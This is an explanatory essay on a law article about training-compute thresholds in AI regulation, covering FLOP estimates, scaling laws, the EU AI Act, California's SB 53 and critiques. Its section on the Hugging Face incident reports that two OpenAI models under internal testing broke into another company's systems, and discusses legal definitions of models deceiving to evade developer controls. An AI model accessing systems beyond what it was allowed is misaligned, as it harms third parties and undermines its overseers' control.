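# The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance: The LawAI Paper and Its Arguments

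## The paper and the quantity it proposes to regulate

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), a law-journal article by Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale, Lennart Heim and Christoph Winter, proposes that laws use training compute to identify the artificial intelligence (AI) models that deserve official attention. Training compute is the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model, and a compute threshold is a set amount above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Pistillo and colleagues want the threshold to work as a filter. Models above it would face reporting duties, tests or other scrutiny, but exceeding it would not by itself show whether a model is dangerous. They also want regulators to be able to revise the threshold, because better training methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability.

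The article appeared in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, hosts the text. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites it as volume 1, issue 1 (2025), pages 26 to 68. That fits the journal's *For Authors* page, where the editors call Spring 2025 their inaugural issue.

The argument was in circulation well before then. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, drew on the article in April 2024 and listed it as forthcoming, and Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, still listed it that way in early 2025. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had introduced what the authors call the first living example of a compute threshold, but President Trump revoked the order on entering office in 2025. The final text records the revocation, so the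 authors knew when they published that one of their two main precedents was gone. LawAI kept defending thresholds, telling a California working group on frontier models in April 2025 that they are "an excellent initial filter", with capability evaluations (tests of what a trained model can do) as a promising complement.

Legislators who want to regulate dangerous AI must first define which models they mean, in terms that a company can apply to its own work. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, for example, addresses organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", so a developer has to guess whether it is one of them. Pistillo and colleagues object to the obvious solution of testing models and regulating those with dangerous capabilities. They argue that the available tests are subjective, predict real-world abilities poorly, and can only take place after the developer has paid for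 and built the model.

In a longer version of Heim's paper from August 2024, Heim and Leonie Koessler split the drafting task into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric corresponds to the features of those models, what value to choose for it, and what to require above that value. Training compute is one answer to the third question. Its merits depend on what the quantity is and how well anyone can measure it.

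### What compute measures

"Compute" can mean the chips and data centres that run AI systems, or the amount of calculation those chips perform on a task. The threshold applies to the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one basic step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Pistillo and colleagues compare the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that one Nvidia A100, a chip built for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP (also written 1e25), the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

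Even lawyers advising on the subject can confuse the two units. A client note, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), defines training compute as the cumulative number of operations "per second", which is a rate rather than a total. Heim recommends using the word "operations" in statutes. This would avoid the confusion and would also cover chips that train models with whole-number arithmetic, as Biden's order did by naming "integer or floating-point operations".

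A developer uses compute at several stages. In pre-training, the model processes a large and varied dataset and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset, and the developer may add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to give answers that people prefer. Pistillo and colleagues say these later enhancements use far less compute than pre-training. Inference, the computation by which the trained model answers a request, follows release. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of users, and total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Both fine-tuning and heavier use of inference can make a model more capable, but a count of pre-training operations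 does not reflect these gains.

### Scaling laws and sudden abilities

Why count operations at all? The answer lies in scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's error falls in a regular way as its developer increases compute, data and parameters together. The error in question is the "loss", a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the correct ones, preferably on data it did not see in training. Researchers usually describe the relationship with a power law, which in its simplest form is:

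L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes. Researchers estimate a and b from completed training runs. If b were 0.05, for instance, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining removable error by about 11%. Despite these diminishing returns, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to the estimates that Pistillo and colleagues cite.

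The formula holds for a given design and training method, and only when data and parameters grow along with compute. Pistillo and colleagues name two weaknesses in the "scaling hypothesis", the prediction that more compute will keep producing more capable systems. First, developers could run short of good data. One estimate is that language models will use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, though synthetic data (text that models generate) may delay this. Second, algorithmic innovation lets developers reach the same result with less compute, so older curves gradually stop describing new models.

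A further difficulty is that regulators are concerned with risk rather than loss. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish performance, meaning technical metrics such as loss, from capability, the ability to complete concrete tasks. Developers measure capability with professional exams or with benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Performance improves smoothly with compute. Capability also tends to improve, but less predictably, and Heim and Koessler mention tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until developers scaled further. In their account, compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and the scaling laws cover only the first.

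The most disputed part of the chain is "emergence", the apparently sudden arrival of an ability as models grow. Pistillo and colleagues cite GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early models in its development scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. At about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, scores jumped well above chance and kept rising with scale.

Some researchers answer that such jumps are an artefact of the scoring. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the test gives credit only when every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. A test that gave partial credit would have shown the underlying skill improving gradually, with no jump.

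Pistillo and colleagues accept that this may explain many cases, but reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. The important measure for a self-driving car, for example, is how often it crashes. The reply is good for their purpose, but it allows that if the jumps come from the scoring, a regulator with the right gradual measure could forecast them. That regulator would then have a better instrument than a count of operations. Heim and Koessler grant that such forecasts might be possible but consider finding the right measure a complex problem. The case for compute therefore requires only that dangerous abilities be hard to predict in practice, whether or not emergence is a real discontinuity. The same uncertainty means that legislators cannot use scaling laws to determine the number of FLOP at which a particular danger begins.

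### Estimating training compute in two ways

Compute has a clear advantage over capability because outsiders can estimate it with a short calculation. In its guidelines on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) accepts two methods of estimating compute.

One works from the design of the model. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the approximation is:

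training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure works backwards to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to commonly cited figures. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold.

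The other method works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 16,384 H100s performs about 6.5 × 10^18 operations per second and would take about 68 days to reach the same 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor would work from the dates of the training run or the cloud provider's bills to estimate the total FLOP. Utilisation is the least certain input because the bills do not show it. If the chips had achieved 50% over those 68 days, the total would be 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter more.

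The Commission's examples show that compute and model size are different. Its "Model A" has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, using about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. "Model C" has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using more compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Repeated data counts each time it is used. Training "Model G" took 164 passes over the same 61 billion tokens, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

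The two methods do not always agree, however. For "Model H", which has one billion parameters, the Commission multiplies 370,000 hours of H100 time by an assumed utilisation of 50% and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the design-based formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to reach that total, three times as many as any other language model on the list. Perhaps the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or the hours covered more than the training of the small model itself. Either way, an outsider who relied on one method could be far off, which matters mainly for models near a threshold. The Commission lets providers choose their method as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%, so a company could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that had used slightly more than 10^25.

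### What counts as training

The formulas also depend on which operations are included, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on this. They follow common usage and count only the final pre-training run, the one that produces the model. The AI Act counts computation across all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission derives from this a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

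| Use of compute | Pistillo and colleagues | European Commission, cumulative count |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning before release | Not counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Not counted | Counted, including discarded samples |
| Exploratory runs that only teach the developer's staff | Not counted | Not counted |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Not counted | Not counted |
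| Training a larger "parent" model whose abilities pass to a smaller one | Not counted | Not counted |

The Commission draws some of its lines on principle and others for convenience. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used for all 100, because it could not have selected the ten without the rest. Synthetic data that anyone can download is exempt, since a provider may be unable to tell it from other public text. For models without systemic risk (the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models), the guidelines also contain a narrower count that covers only operations that directly update the parameters, so "training compute" has two meanings in the same document. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

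Heim and Koessler defend the narrow count on practical grounds. If fine-tuning counted, they argue, developers might have to report and test every fine-tuned version again, and many more companies would come under the rules. This is a fair worry, but legislators can address it separately. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new one only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Such rules exempt companies that make small modifications and still allow all of the original developer's compute to be counted. Heim has since worked with the broader measure himself in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025),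 a study he co-wrote for the Commission's research centre. Ansari describes it as the most technically detailed defence of the EU's approach.

The choice of which compute to count makes no practical difference as long as pre-training uses far more than everything else. Otherwise, the same model can be above or below a threshold depending on what is counted. If a developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the final pre-training run and another 3 × 10^24 on private synthetic data and fine-tuning, the model would be under a threshold of 10^25 by the article's count and over it by the EU's.

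## How laws use a compute threshold

Crossing a compute threshold can have several legal consequences. The developer may have a duty to report, or the law may presume that the model is among the most capable, which the developer can try to rebut. Crossing the threshold can also put the model or the company into a regulated class, or make it unlawful to continue without a permit. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* covers rules or proposals of each kind. Since it was published, three American states have passed laws on frontier models.

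| Effect of crossing | Rule or proposal | Threshold (operations) | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Rebuttable presumption | EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | General-purpose model | In force |
| Regulated class | California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
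| Regulated class | California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
| Regulated class | New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Need for a permit | Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 | Upper of two compute tiers | Safety plan | Proposal only |

The same model can therefore be regulated in Europe but not in the United States. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is over the European threshold but well under the US threshold of 10^26.

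### The European Union's presumption

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models in two layers, and compute helps to define both. For the lower layer, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative criterion that a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold but is too narrow to be general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still qualify. Providers in this layer must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

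The upper layer consists of models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. It presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

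On paper, the test is a model's capability, as established by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies." When the Commission issued its guidelines, it had not yet specified those tools, which it would do through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Until then, the Commission reads the law as requiring providers to come forward only on the basis of compute. A provider must do so if it has exceeded 10^25 FLOP or has modified someone else's high-impact model heavily enough to become responsible for it.

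According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a company planning a model that will take 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP should estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. It has two weeks from learning that it will cross the threshold to notify the Commission, which expects the figure to two significant digits and a description of the method. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life, because later training may push the total over.

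With its notification, the company may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The company has the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, preferably with details of the design and training data. The Commission will also consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, since in its view such a model still poses risks that the company must keep managing. The duties apply until the Commission tells the company that it has accepted the arguments.

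A provider that has to give notice before training can only forecast what the model will be able to do, and Pistillo and colleagues defend compute thresholds partly because such forecasts are unreliable. The presumption therefore matters most when neither side has good evidence about the model.

Another problem is that the threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission accepts that "high-impact" does not refer to a fixed level of ability. A model trained with slightly more compute than the threshold falls further behind the leading models each year. If the threshold stays the same, more and more providers will have a sound rebuttal, and the exception may become routine.

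The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using the criteria in an annex. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model over the threshold, the Commission may designate the model and fine the company. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

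Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for such models, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Releasing a smaller model as open source excuses its provider from some paperwork, but these models get no open-source exemption. Pistillo and colleagues want a threshold to trigger much of this scrutiny. The security and mitigation duties go further, because they apply before anyone has established that the model is dangerous.

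### What changed by December 2026

The threshold is still 10^25 after one round of amendments, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the law as consolidated to 27 July 2026. That text includes the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's client update, summarizes the regulation and lists no change to the compute threshold.

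LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises a press report on an internal Commission note, which listed a review of the AI Act's compute threshold among the year's priorities and ranked the systemic-risk criteria lower. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months, according to the same report.

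Enforcement, by contrast, has changed a great deal since the duties took effect on 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could not punish a breach. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

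The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Reporting and permits in the United States

Executive Order 14110 set a higher threshold but imposed a much lighter requirement. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to report to the federal government on the work, the results of its adversarial tests and the measures it had taken to meet safety objectives. The company did not need approval, and no test result would have stopped the training. The order also set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

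A second part of the order would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The Department of Commerce proposed rules for both parts in 2024, but the rule for cloud providers did not specify an amount of compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, then issued another requiring officials to review everything done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

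Permit proposals would impose the heaviest requirements on developers. A framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King would have required notice of development, evaluation and a licence before deployment for models above a compute threshold. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 had two tiers. Developers of lower-compute models would have registered them and run benchmarks, while those above the higher threshold would have submitted a safety plan and obtained a permit before training or deployment. Pistillo and colleagues also mention proposals for a ceiling above which nobody could train a model, with narrow exceptions such as a multinational safety consortium. An error in the threshold matters far more under a permit requirement, which could delay a harmless model or prevent it from being built, than under a reporting requirement, which would add some paperwork.

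### Regulated classes in state law

California's SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. The second condition would have become more important as computing grew cheaper. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, so a run of that size costs $100 million at about $1.42 per chip-hour. Below that price, a developer could have exceeded the compute threshold without the model being covered.

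The California bill sets a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuned models, while the European Commission sets its limit at one-third of the compute used to train the original model. The two limits nearly coincide when the original model took 10^26 FLOP to train. If it took 6 × 10^26, the European limit rises to 2 × 10^26, nearly seven times the California limit. The Commission says it uses a proportion because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

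If a company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the cutoff is a third of the relevant statutory or indicative threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. The rule can therefore be stricter for a developer's customers when the developer keeps its training compute secret.

After the governor vetoed SB 1047, California enacted SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It separates the model from the company in three definitions:

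- A **frontier model** is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.
- A **frontier developer** is a person who has trained such a model, or started to, and who has used or intends to use that much compute.
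- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Only large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

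A 10^26 training run costs so much that few small companies will attempt one, so the distinction mostly helps new laboratories with rich investors and little revenue. A corporation that trains only below 10^26 is in neither class, whatever its revenue and however capable its models. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the European rebuttal or designation, so a developer cannot leave the class by proving that its model is weak, and the state cannot add a dangerous model that used less compute.

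New York's RAISE Act also combines a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue threshold of $500 million. The companies it covers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) by The Paypers, a financial news site. Like the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and singles out large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

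### Compute where no threshold exists

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts and agencies could consider compute even when applying existing laws that don't mention it. They could treat it as one sign of how risky a system is, alongside its capabilities, its field of use and its safeguards.

The LawAI paper's main example is negligence, the part of tort law that compensates people for harm caused by carelessness. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and that the harm was foreseeable. Scaling laws are public knowledge, so a developer that uses more compute should expect a more capable model, one that could do more damage and that criminals will have more reason to misuse or steal. A company's promises may add to its duty. If it has made a voluntary commitment to security testing, or has a policy that ties its safeguards to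 a model's abilities, a judge could consider training compute in deciding how much protection the promise required.

A court, however, would usually have better evidence than compute. By the time of a trial, the parties can examine the model, the company's test results and internal messages, and the harm itself. A major advantage of compute for a regulator is that it is available before training, but this matters little once the harm has occurred.

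Compute could still matter in two situations. In the first, thieves copy a model midway through training, before the company has run its main tests. The court has to decide what security was reasonable at that date, when the company had no final results but planned to use, say, 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In the second, a company never tested its model properly and now pleads ignorance. The size of its training run would support the argument that it should have tested properly.

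In both cases compute helps to prove that the developer should have investigated or taken precautions, but it is much weaker evidence that the developer could have foreseen the particular kind of harm. The fact that a model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train does not show whether it could help someone attack a water supply. Both sides can use the argument from emergence. A defendant can say that nobody could have predicted the ability in question, and the claimant can answer that unpredictable abilities are a known hazard of large models, so the company should have tested. The claimant has the stronger argument on the duty to test, but would still need other evidence that a reasonable test would have found the danger.

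Low compute would also be a poor defence. Pistillo and colleagues accept that small models trained on biological or chemical data can be dangerous, so a court should not conclude that harm was unforeseeable just because a model was trained with little compute.

Misleading safety claims are a second example. The federal Lanham Act allows businesses to sue over false advertising, and federal and state consumer protection laws also prohibit deceptive claims. If a company promised to repeat its safety tests whenever it used four times as much compute, its training records would show directly whether it had kept the promise. If it promised safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability, compute would be only indirect evidence, and test results would be better. SB 53 now addresses part of this problem by forbidding frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements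 about catastrophic risk from their models. Compute determines which developers the rule covers, but other evidence is needed to establish whether a statement was false.

Pistillo and colleagues describe no judgment that relied on training compute in any of these ways. It is unclear whether a court has done so since they wrote, and their argument remains a prediction about how judges might reason.

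The argument is stronger for government agencies. Before adopting a significant rule, a federal agency has to estimate its costs and benefits, which requires knowing roughly how many models and companies the rule would cover. The agency can estimate those numbers using compute. According to Pistillo and colleagues, only two models had exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, compared with more than 200 when they wrote. Counting models by capability would be harder, because someone would first have to run the same tests on every model.

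Other uses depend on the agency. The Environmental Protection Agency might consider a system's compute in an environmental assessment because training and inference consume resources. It would not need to judge whether the system has dangerous abilities. More speculatively, the Food and Drug Administration could treat a large change in training compute as one sign that a manufacturer has changed a medical device's software enough to need a new review.

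## The case for compute as a filter, tested claim by claim

The argument in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* rests on six claims about training compute:

1. It correlates with a model's capabilities, and so with its risks.
2. Developers cannot do without it, and cannot easily stay under a threshold without ending up with a weaker model.
3. It is objective and countable.
4. A developer can estimate it before training.
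5. Outsiders can verify it afterwards.
6. It is expensive, so a threshold spares small companies, academics and individuals.

The case for compute as a filter depends mostly on its correlation with risk. Without that correlation, the other claims would show only that regulators can easily measure something irrelevant. The practical claims matter because test results, the main alternative, are closer to what regulators care about but harder to use. California's legislature seems to have had similar concerns. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, officials who review SB 53's definitions must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies to it, how simple that is to determine, and whether anyone else can verify it.

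### Whether compute tracks risk

Pistillo and colleagues concede that fine-tuning, better prompting and other post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, at far lower cost. On those figures, a model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP could end up as capable as an unenhanced model pre-trained with 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator who knows only the model's pre-training compute cannot tell where in that range it falls.

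This would matter less if every developer made the same improvements, because the models would stay in the same order and only the number of FLOP that corresponds to a given ability would be out of date. The order can change when one developer is much better at post-training than another, or when users find improvements after release.

Developers can also increase capability with inference compute, for example by asking a model the same question many times and keeping the best answer. A company can therefore get an equally capable system with less training compute by using more inference compute. Pistillo and colleagues consider counting inference compute as well, but think it may be impractical because developers rarely publish the data and researchers know less about how it relates to capability. Inference compute also affects how much harm a model of fixed ability can do. Someone with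 enough chips can run many copies at once, for example to spread disinformation faster and tailor it to more people.

Small specialised models are a separate problem. Researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool designed to avoid toxic molecules, and within hours it had proposed tens of thousands of toxic ones. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, also took very little compute to train compared with a leading language model. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a compute threshold may not be a practical restriction in some scientific fields. They limit their claim to large general-purpose models, where the concern is undiscovered abilities.

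Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, wrote the best-known critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict what models can do at a given scale. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. Within a year, a version of Llama 3 with only 8 billion parameters outperformed it.

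The example is less damaging than it looks, because it compares parameters rather than compute. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the design-based formula, training took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for the Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. The newer model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, though it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. Even so, a fivefold reduction in under a year is a serious problem for a law with a fixed compute threshold.

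The usual reply to Hooker is that a filter need not be precise. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to file a report and run some tests, which show that the model is harmless. This is a good answer as long as the duties are light. It does not help with a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody examines that model further. The European Commission can at least designate such a model itself, but California has no equivalent power. The objection about missed models is therefore harder to answer, and most of the evidence from 2026 concerns it.

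### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months. This is an older figure, from before 2025. If it held, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability would fall as follows:

compute needed after t months = 10^26 × 2^(−t/9)

A tenfold reduction takes about 3.3 halvings, or 30 months. A result that initially took 10^26 FLOP would then take 10^25, and about 10^24 after five years.

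More recent figures are informal. In a LessWrong forum reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that new pre-training methods available in 2026 give about a threefold gain in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. If that were a normal year's progress, the tenfold reduction would take about 25 months, but the gain may not repeat.

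A compute threshold still covers some developers even when the compute needed for a given ability falls, as long as the leading developers use the efficiency gains to train stronger models. New abilities then appear first above the threshold and only later become achievable below it. Pistillo and colleagues value this interval because it gives researchers and governments time to study an ability and prepare defences before many more developers have it. This argument holds only if the leading models are above the threshold when they first appear.

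### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. These included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's compute and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. AI laboratories usually keep such figures secret from competitors. He acknowledged that publishing this one had a downside, but thought the issue was important enough to justify it.

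Anthropic did not name the models in its statement or explain how it had counted. backslashN reports a later clarification that the figure includes post-training, which brings it close to the count that SB 53 uses. It is unclear whether Anthropic included the compute for synthetic data, or whether some of the models had learned from larger ones. Nesov reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. He also speculates that one of the smaller Opus models learned partly from Mythos. If he is right, the official count for that model leaves out some of the computation behind its abilities.

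The legal effect in California could be considerable. SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a new frontier model, so Anthropic would have had no legal duty to publish one for most of the year's Claude models.

This may refute only the number, not the idea of a filter. For a filter to work, the most capable models must have used more compute than nearly all the others, but they don't have to exceed any particular amount. A leading model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, for instance, would be below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York but at six times the European one. On that reading, the American legislators set the threshold too high.

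McCandlish said that some models used considerably less than 10^26. If any of the leading ones used only about 10^25, the European threshold is also close to missing leading models, and lowering it would bring in many ordinary ones. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, the same compute produces a more capable model at one company than at another, and a threshold low enough to catch the most efficient developer's most capable models will also catch weaker models from the rest. Regulators could still use such a filter, but they would have to examine more harmless models to find the dangerous ones.

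The disclosure is strong evidence against treating 10^26 as the boundary of the frontier. It also weakens the case for a correlation between compute and capability, though by how much depends on figures Anthropic has not published. McCandlish still considers compute an important basis of AI research. He supports a lower threshold, and also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

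### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing an article in Politico, reports that OpenAI disclosed this itself and that no duty under SB 53 applied. There are three explanations for this gap in SB 53's coverage, and only one involves compute.

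McCandlish says that the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone, which implies that the models had used less compute than that. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the incident did not meet the law's "reporting threshold". That phrase could refer to the amount of compute or to the seriousness of the incident.

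The second explanation is the definition of a critical safety incident. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* summarises it as certain deadly harms, loss of control, and deceptive techniques outside testing. The statute is narrower. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that exposed confidential data but injured nobody could easily fall outside the definition, however much compute the model had used.

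The third possibility is that the law did not apply to the models because OpenAI had not released them. OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation, and to cover "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The duty to publish a transparency report begins only at release, but other parts of the law apply earlier. LegiScan's *Bill Text*, for example, describes a confidential channel for large frontier developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

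California published its recommendations for stronger rules in November 2026. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. Wider reporting would address the incident definition, and testing at every stage would address the timing. The announcement also proposes baseline standards for "all AI companies", which, taken literally, would not need a compute filter.

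It is still unclear which gap kept the incident from being reportable, and more than one may have applied. If the models were under 10^26, the filter excluded a case that mattered. But a lower threshold probably would not have made the incident reportable, because the injury requirement would still have applied. The incident is therefore weaker evidence against compute thresholds than Anthropic's own figures are.

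### Staying under the threshold

Developers need compute to train a model, but they may still be able to avoid a compute threshold. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a developer who cuts training compute will usually lose capability, so evasion defeats its own purpose. They also acknowledge that companies could account for their compute creatively, divide or outsource the work, or move it to data centres in a country with laxer rules.

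In a later article, Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that can reduce training compute while preserving or even improving capability: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding a smaller model into a larger one, and spending more compute on inference. All four are ordinary engineering methods, so a developer might fall below a threshold without intending to avoid it. Regulators would find this difficult to punish as misconduct, unlike hiding a training run.

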